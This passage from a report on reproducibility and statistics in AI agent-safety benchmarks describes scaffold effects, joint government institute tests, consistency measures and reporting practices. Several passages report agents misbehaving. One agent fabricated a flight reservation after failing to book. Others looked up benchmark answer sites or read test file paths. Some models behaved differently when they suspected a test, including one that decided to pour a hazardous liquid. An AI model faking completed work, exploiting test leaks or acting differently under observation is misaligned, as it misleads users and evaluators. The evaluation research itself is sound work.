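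The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter as much as its structure. With a critic, whose job included looking for biased answers, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the instructions. Strong instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2 to 22 points. The models more often replied that the answer could not be determined, even when it could.

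A scoring bug can also look like an effect of the scaffold. In a small test of commercial agent frameworks, two seemed to differ by 48 points on the questions about AI. The scoring program had read the first word of answers such as "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. The scores had looked plausible, and Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers.

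### The reliability of a combined score

Gringras also estimated how much of the variation in the results came from each part of the experiment. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. (The February figures, before the exclusions, were 19.3% and 0.4%.)

The 15.1% mainly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how much rankings differ. With direct questions, 91% of answers were safe on BBQ but only 34% on the sycophancy test. A harder benchmark can lower every model's score without changing the models' order. Differences in rankings depend on the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning how far the models' relative positions shift from one benchmark to the next. This interaction accounted for 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 1.5% due to overall differences between the models.

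The generalisability coefficient, G, combines these effects into an estimate of how well an average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models. For four benchmarks and four ways of asking, the standard formula is

G = *V*<sub>m</sub> ÷ (*V*<sub>m</sub> + *V*<sub>mb</sub>/4 + *V*<sub>ms</sub>/4 + *V*<sub>r</sub>/16).

*V*<sub>m</sub> is the variance of the models' underlying safety levels. *V*<sub>mb</sub> and *V*<sub>ms</sub> measure how much the models' relative positions shift between benchmarks and between scaffolds, and *V*<sub>r</sub> is the remaining variance. If G were 1, the models' relative scores would stay the same under a new choice of similar benchmarks and scaffolds. If G were 0, the average would not help predict which model would score as safer under that new choice.

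The estimate of G was 0.25. Gringras puts *V*<sub>m</sub> at about 0.0007, so the models' underlying levels have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A G of 0.25 then implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average, which is larger than the typical difference between models. Gringras estimates that even 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G only to 0.51.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be anywhere from completely unreliable to quite reliable. The interval is wide because the calculation uses only five models, excluding Gemini, which had no valid sycophancy results. Gringras computed the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, allowing repeats, and G depended heavily on which models were drawn. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised the estimate of G to 0.58.

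Before the exclusions, the estimate was 0, with an interval from 0 to 0.75. Even those figures were not enough to justify the February post's conclusion that no combined score of these tests has any reliability. The data give no good reason to trust a combined score, but they do not prove that one is useless.

These results may not carry over to agent-safety benchmarks. All four tests require only written answers, so a model can't do harm through its actions in any of them. The scaffolds were also simple. ReAct, for example, had only a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt.

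Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Many small decisions about prompts and scoring could have favoured Opus without anyone noticing. Without Opus, the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3, so that finding does not depend on Opus. But leaving it out cannot show whether its own scores are too high. Testing that would require repeating the study with software built using a different model.

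### Joint tests by government institutes

In late 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, initially differed by more than five points, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and the US and Singapore had used the same eight.

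The institutes shared their code and read the outputs together. They traced the gap to how their programs extracted the answers and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%.

A second gap came from different prompting rather than a mistake. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score was 82.7% in the US institute's test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in the UK's. The US team had spent more time on its prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Its score shows what the model can do with careful prompting, while the other two show what it does with basic instructions.

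Institutes have many more choices to make when they test agents. In June 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes published a joint test of three unnamed agent models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 office and customer-service scenarios with no attacker. In one, an agent must send meeting notes to everyone who attended without showing the outside guests a remark about possible legal action.

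Each institute contributed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 ten times per model. They agreed on the criteria for each scenario and used the same LLM judge, but each built its own testing software. A language model played the user in both institutes' tests. In Singapore, the simulated user talked to the agent directly, while in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The tools and the limits on run length also differed.

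The scores below were calculated from the published counts for all 12 scenarios. Correctness is the share of task requirements that the agent met, and safety is the share of data-handling requirements that it met, leaving out those that never came into play:

| | Correctness, Singapore | Correctness, Korea | Safety, Singapore | Safety, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83.5% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
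| Model B | 92.5% | 85.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Model C | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 81.3% |

Both institutes would pick model B as the safest. On correctness, B is clearly first and C second in Singapore, but in Korea B is slightly behind A and C is last.

Part of the difference comes from unfinished runs. Singapore left out 17 runs that reached its limit, eight of them by model C, while Korea had none. If every requirement in those 17 runs counted as unmet, A would move ahead of C in Singapore's results too, but B would still lead with about 89%. The remaining disagreement over A and B could come from the tools, the simulated user or the judge, and the design cannot separate their effects.

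Agents often completed tasks correctly but not safely. In one Singaporean scenario, a pushy customer asks for a supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. When Singapore ran it, models A and C each met every task requirement in all ten runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. Across all scenarios, between 17% and 48% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model and the institute.

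The institutes checked about a tenth of the runs by hand. People agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the requirements in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement was lowest for model B in Korea, where people disagreed with the judge on 6 of 72 task requirements (8%). That is more than the 1.8-point gap between A and B, so the judge's errors alone could have decided their order there.

Most of the disagreements were about interpretation. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without passing on sensitive data. It read only the titles and never opened the issues that contained the data. The judge considered this safe, while the human reviewer thought the run had not tested safety.

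The simulated user also introduced variation. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it began to act as the assistant and offered to help the agent, mostly when paired with model B. In a flight-booking scenario, it once confirmed a nonexistent reservation, with an invented number and flight times. The agent then continued with this false information, which the test itself had introduced.

The flight-booking scenario was also the only one in which agents said they were in a simulation. After a card payment failed, one agent said the site looked like a demo and searched for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site, so it made up the reservation and added the flights to the calendar. An agent that believed the booking was real might have reported the failure to the user.

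### Repeated runs

Even with identical software and settings, an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures this for 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has a consistency of 0.36. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which some runs succeeded and others failed.

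Average consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent can have high consistency because it regularly fails. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed only 17% of its tasks but had a consistency of 0.80.

Consistency can also show how far a score would move if somebody repeated the test. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which equals (1 − consistency) ÷ 4. The standard error of a score from one run of *N* tasks is therefore about

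√((1 − average consistency) ÷ 4*N*).

With 100 tasks and an average consistency of 0.69, a typical value in the tracker, this is 2.8 percentage points. Two runs of the same agent would then often differ by four points or more. Three of the agents have accuracies of 79.0%, 79.1% and 80.0%, so a single run of each on 100 tasks could easily rank them in any order.

The tracker covers ordinary tasks, but the same formula applies to attacks. If an attack always works on some cases and never on the rest, repeating the test gives the same result. If it works half the time on every case, one run of 100 cases has a standard error of five percentage points. This variation may explain some of the disagreement between Wang and colleagues' rankings, which are based on single runs.

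The Princeton team found that agents coped well with technical faults in their tools, but some were much more sensitive than others to superficial rewording of the instructions.

### Recognising a test

While checking their software, the Princeton researchers found the benchmark's name, GAIA, in some file paths. An agent that read those paths could detect that it was being tested. The researchers also found agents going straight to websites that host GAIA's answers. They have since removed the name from the paths and blocked common answer sites.

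A model might behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which could affect its safety score even if no answers are available. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, looked for such suspicions in the models' written reasoning on hazardous tasks. They appeared in 19% of single-exchange tests and in 6% of tests where the model acted step by step and observed the results. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the runs where it voiced a suspicion and in 39% of the runs where it did not.

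This difference does not show that suspicion made the model safer, because some tasks may be so obviously dangerous that they both look like a test and are easy to refuse. Suspicion can also lead a model to carry out a dangerous task. In one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, but then decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and did so. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

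Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. In one study summarized in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, it had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to behave differently in one. A model that is good at detecting tests therefore does not necessarily have misleading scores.

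The effect on a ranking depends on how much the models differ in their suspicion of being tested. Suppose suspicion caused a model's unsafe rate to fall from 39% to 24%, and the model was suspicious in a fifth of its runs. Its measured rate would be 36%, three points below its rate when it suspects nothing. That could rank it above a slightly safer model that never suspects a test, but not above a much safer one.

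This correction is hard to estimate for the leading commercial models. In *SayDo*, the GPT models' reasoning was visible too rarely to support a conclusion. For Claude Fable 5.2, only summaries of the reasoning were available. These contained no sign of suspicion, but the full reasoning may have.

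## Practices that make measurements reproducible and comparable

Recomputing a published score from the recorded runs requires only the records and the scoring code. Running the test again to get a similar score also requires the same model and test software. Scores from different studies can be compared only if both studies were run and scored the same way, or if somebody can correct for the differences.

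### What to fix and what to publish

| | To recompute a score | To repeat the run | To compare two studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Publish them | Publish them, so that others can trace a difference | Publish them, so that one scorer can grade both sets |
| Scorer | Publish the code and every judge's grades | Use the same version and judge snapshot | Use the same scorer for both |
| Score direction | State it | State it | Make both scores run the same way |
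| Model snapshot and access date | State them | Use the same snapshot | State them for every model |
| Harness version, prompts and tools | State them | Use the same ones | Use the same ones, or tune them equally for every model |
| Attempts per case | State the number and how the score combines them | Use the same number | Use the same number |
| Attacker's budget and knowledge | State them | Use the same ones | Use the same ones |

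Wang and colleagues published their stored logs and analysis scripts, so anyone can recompute their results without calling a model. Some checks need more than printed scores. For example, readers cannot tell from the scores in the comparison by Li and colleagues whether the AgentDojo column runs in the stated direction.

A new run is harder to control. Wang and colleagues note that rerunning their models depends on commercial services whose exact version and routing outsiders cannot fully hold constant. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed advice on this. The network is the one that reported the 2024 joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, and has since changed its name. Its guide warns that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the least random setting, for example because of how the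 provider batches requests. Two providers may also run the same open model at different numerical precision or with different limits on input length. The guide recommends starting with a small trial run to check that the results are close to published ones.

A repetition succeeds if its score differs from the first by no more than the expected error. If a model fails in 10% of 200 independent cases, chance alone will often change the failure rate by several percentage points in a second run, and a difference of up to about six points is unremarkable. A second run with a 15% failure rate would not show that the first result was wrong.

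For comparisons between models, the guide separates how evaluators score outputs from how they obtain them. Scoring should always be the same, but whether prompts should be the same depends on the question. A fixed prompt shows how models respond to one set of instructions, while a prompt tuned for each model shows more of what each can do. Evaluators face the same choice with attacks. They can use identical injected text against every model, or give an attacker the same budget to adapt to each one.

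Evaluators need separate test items for tuning, or the final score will be too favourable to whatever they tuned. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios, so this split would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. The guide says that the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentages. A small safety benchmark would do better to take its tuning items from elsewhere.

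### What the guides recommend

Li and colleagues propose that every new agent-safety benchmark report at least eight things:

1. the threat model and what the agent has authority to do
2. how realistic the environment is
3. a measure that covers both safety and utility
4. how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
5. harm scores weighted by severity
6. variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
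7. how the developers checked any LLM judge
8. the correlation with capability benchmarks

Benchmark developers often omit simpler facts. In Li and colleagues' comparison table, 26 of the 45 works lack a task count or a tool count.

The list would help readers spot a model that is safe only because it refuses everything, but it does not mention exact model versions, raw logs or score direction. A benchmark could meet all eight requirements and still have a column of scores reversed, with no way for outsiders to check. The correlation with capability also needs to be measured on a large panel of models, because it can change greatly as the panel grows, as it did in the audit by Wang and colleagues.

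The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers whether the tasks and scorer work and how developers report results. BenchmarkCards, which Wang and colleagues cite, is a standard format for describing a benchmark's objectives, methods, intended uses and limitations. Evertz and colleagues focus on security research with language models and keep an online appendix of recommendations for each of the nine pitfalls they identify. To avoid model ambiguity, they ask researchers to report the exact model snapshot, including details such as the endpoint version, commit ID or access date, and the quantization level of open models.

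NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and reporting results. The international network's July 2026 guide still cites this draft. A later NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different kind of evaluation, which measures how much a model helps people do something.

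AI 800-2 covers agents but concentrates on capabilities. The international guide excludes agent tests, attacks on safeguards and tests of a model's behavioural tendencies, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. Most of the benchmarks discussed here therefore fall outside the main subject of both guides.

The guides overlap most on three points. Li and colleagues, BenchmarkCards and both official guides call for a clear statement of what a test is for. Li and colleagues and the official guides also call for measures of uncertainty. Li and colleagues and the international network call for evidence that an LLM judge can be trusted. The network says this evidence should come from comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample.

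The network's list of records to keep is the fullest. It includes the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings, along with separate logs of the tested model's work and the judge's grading. The network also recommends labelling each log as a trial, tuning or final run, so that nobody confuses them.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It says the NIST draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task, argue that a developer can work around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not one that fails different tasks each time, and that a single run cannot distinguish the two.

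#### Evidence that the practices change results

In their work on CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found one fault that had overstated success by 32.5 percentage points and another whose correction lowered success rates by 10 points. In the joint test by three government institutes, sharing code and reading the outputs together led to corrections that raised Singapore's mathematics score by more than six points.

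Errors in a benchmark can also distort measurements of how well a model predicts its own success. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so looks overconfident. The Princeton researchers compared agents' stated confidence with the agents' results on τ-bench. After they removed tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's predictions scored better.

All of these changes came from checking tasks, scorers and outputs. Documentation alone doesn't change a score, but it can stop people from using the score for the wrong purpose or help them find an error.

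### How many runs a comparison needs

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 earned full credit on 2 of 50 harmful AgentHarm tasks and GLM-5.1 on 6 of 50. The rates are 4% and 12%, so one model appears to do three times as much harm. The Wilson confidence interval, which works well for small counts, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives 1% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and 6% to 24% for GLM-5.1. If the two models were equally safe, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

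Suppose the true rates really are 4% and 12%. The number of independent runs per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 level is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

This works out to 7.84 × 0.144 ÷ 0.0064, or 176 runs per model, and a slightly more careful formula gives 180. With 50 runs per model, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%. Smaller differences need far more runs, and telling 4% from 6% would take about 1,860 per model.

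Comparing many models at once can also produce false differences. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally safe and an evaluator tested every pair at the 0.05 level, about three pairs would appear to differ by chance. The evaluator should therefore use a stricter threshold or decide in advance which pairs matter.

#### Paired tests on shared items

The calculation above treats the two models' results as unrelated. But benchmarks usually give every model the same items, and hard items tend to defeat several models. A paired test uses this by looking only at the items on which two models differ. Suppose that models P and Q each run once on the same 100 cases:

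| | Q fails | Q is safe |
|---|---|---|
| P fails | 3 | 1 |
| P is safe | 9 | 87 |

On the same 100 cases, model P fails in 4 and model Q in 12. The 90 cases where both models have the same result don't help show which is safer. In the other ten, Q alone fails in nine and P alone in one. If the models were equally safe, either model would be equally likely to be the one that fails in each of these ten cases, and a split of 9 to 1 or more extreme, in either direction, would have a probability of 22 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.02. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A comparable test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of 0.07.

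With this much overlap between the models' failures, a paired test would need about 120 shared cases for 80% power, instead of 180. If the failures overlapped no more than expected by chance, pairing would not reduce the number of cases needed. A paired test also requires results for each case, which is a good reason to publish them and not just the average.

#### Correlated items

Many benchmarks create cases by varying a smaller number of scenarios. If a model fails one version of a scenario, it is more likely to fail the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new scenario would. If there are *k* runs or versions per scenario and their results have a correlation of *c*, then *n* runs are worth about

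*n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. AgentHarm has 440 tasks, made from 110 basic tasks with four versions each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 440 are worth 176 independent tasks, about the number needed to separate 4% from 12%.

The same formula applies to repeated runs. Running each of ODCV-Bench's 40 scenarios five times with one prompt gives 200 runs, but with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, they provide only about as much information as 67 independent runs. That is better than running each scenario once, but 200 different scenarios would be much better. Five repetitions are still useful for measuring consistency, as Princeton recommends.

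This adjustment applies to claims about similar scenarios in general. If a developer wants to know only how a model behaves in these particular 40, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty, and every repetition makes the answer more precise. NIST uses the term generalized accuracy for the broader claim in AI 800-3, its report on statistical models for benchmarks. Such a model can estimate how difficult each item is as well as how well each AI model does. In its simplest form,

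log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item,

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds on the item. NIST tried this approach on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks, and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. It depends on assumptions about how items vary, so a paired test is easier to check when the question concerns just two models.

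### A model report for one benchmark

A short report can put these numbers together. AgentHarm's design suits one well because every harmful task has a harmless counterpart. Suppose that a benchmark of this kind has 200 tasks of each sort, and model P attempts each once. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The report would begin with the benchmark and harness versions, the exact model snapshot and provider, the date, the number of attempts, the scorer, and a note that a lower harm rate is safer. It would then give the counts, in a confusion matrix with extra columns for failed attempts and unreadable outputs:

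| | Completed | Tried and failed | Refused | Unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 16 | 10 | 164 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless tasks | 150 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 200 |

P attempted at least 26 harmful tasks and completed 16. From these two counts, a reader can tell that P avoided some harm only because it failed, and that a more capable version might do more.

Three simple programs provide baselines. One refuses everything, one does nothing at all, and an imaginary one completes every task it receives:

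| | Model P | Refuses everything | Does nothing | Completes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks completed | 8–13% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75–81% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 9–15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced score | 0.81–0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The balanced score is the mean of the share of harmful tasks not completed and the share of harmless tasks completed. Like balanced accuracy, it is 0.5 for each of the three programs. It should not replace the rows above it, because a developer may care much more about harm than about lost usefulness.

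The ranges for P come from its unreadable outputs. If none of the ten unreadable outputs on harmful tasks did harm, the harm rate is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. If all ten did, it is 26 ÷ 200, or 13%. These bounds exclude sampling error, which gives 95% intervals of 5% to 13% around the lower figure and 9% to 18% around the higher one, so a cautious range is 5% to 18%.

The last entry is a rank interval, the range of positions consistent with the data. Suppose four other models completed 3, 12, 20 and 60 of the harmful tasks and produced no unreadable outputs. P is third by count. After correcting for four comparisons, P differs significantly only from the models with 3 and 60, so its rank could be anywhere from second to fourth. Counting P's unreadable outputs as harmful would move it to fourth but would not change the interval.

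### One common suite or separate scores

Li and colleagues want researchers to agree on a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks that covers every category of risk, so that developers test all models on the same material and anyone can follow progress over time. By contrast, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft from August 2026 as a four-stage method with which organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

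Developers could run a common suite of ten benchmarks and publish the ten results separately, without a combined score. Each user could then give most weight to the risks that matter in their own setting. A company whose agent reads email from strangers but takes orders only from staff, for example, would care more about injection than about misuse. An average would hide how a model did on each, and the estimated reliability of Gringras's combined score, 0.25, gives little reason to trust an average over different safety tests.

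The proposed suite is also rather small for its purpose. Li and colleagues have ten risk categories, so 8 to 10 benchmarks would provide about one main test for each. If a model did badly on the only injection test, nobody could tell whether it was vulnerable to injections or just poorly suited to that benchmark's tools and scorer. Campbell and Fiske's approach requires at least two different tests of the same property. Fewer categories with two tests each would give firmer results but would leave some risks out.

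### Public or private tests

Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. The international network therefore suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISI (now CAISSI). It has 600 questions that Scale keeps private because, according to its policy head, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

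NIST also began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It therefore does not yet compare models on agent safety. NIST warned against overinterpreting early results from so few datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

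Keeping a test private helps keep its items out of training data, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Outside researchers found the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench because they could inspect the tasks and scorers. With a private test, readers have to trust the organiser to find such faults. Even private items may reach the developer during testing if the model runs on the developer's servers.

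A benchmark can publish a random half of its items along with the scorer and keep the other half private. If a model failed 5% of 200 public cases and 15% of 200 private ones, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, and there would be strong reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the public half. The organiser could later publish the private items and write new ones, but tests from different years would need to share some items. Otherwise, a change in difficulty could look like a change in safety.

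### Standard or adaptive attacks

Standard attacks are easier to repeat exactly, but adaptive attacks come closer to the worst case. An evaluator can report results from both, along with the attacker's budget and knowledge.

The safest way to rank models is to test them all in a single study, using one adaptive attacker with the same budget against each model. Laboratories could also share an automated attacker, but they would have to fix its exact model snapshot, because the success rates that Hofer and colleagues measured depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. Any shared attacker will become outdated, so laboratories may get matching results even after its attacks have become weak.

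### Whether scores predict incidents in deployment

Better records and larger samples make a score easier to reproduce, but they are not evidence that it predicts harm outside the test. Li and colleagues found that nobody had validated the agent-safety benchmarks they surveyed against data on real incidents. Wang and colleagues compared safety scores with results on other tests, which they describe as stand-ins for real-world harm.

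The Princeton researchers mention a growing number of field reports that agents' results in use differ from their benchmark performance. Those reports are a reason for caution, but they concern performance in general and do not show whether the model with the better safety score causes fewer incidents.

A direct study would need incident rates for several models, and serious incidents may be rare. If one model causes 1 incident per 100,000 runs and another causes 2, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 2.4 million runs of each model. The models would also have to do similar work with similar permissions and safeguards. If companies give their riskiest tasks to the model with the best safety score, that model could have the most incidents even if it is the safest.

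The Princeton researchers recommend learning from aviation, where staff can report safety problems anonymously to a central system. Such reports could reveal kinds of failure that no benchmark covers. The reports alone would not be enough to calculate incident rates, because nobody files a report when a run goes well. Companies would also have to disclose how many runs each model snapshot completed and what the agents had permission to do.
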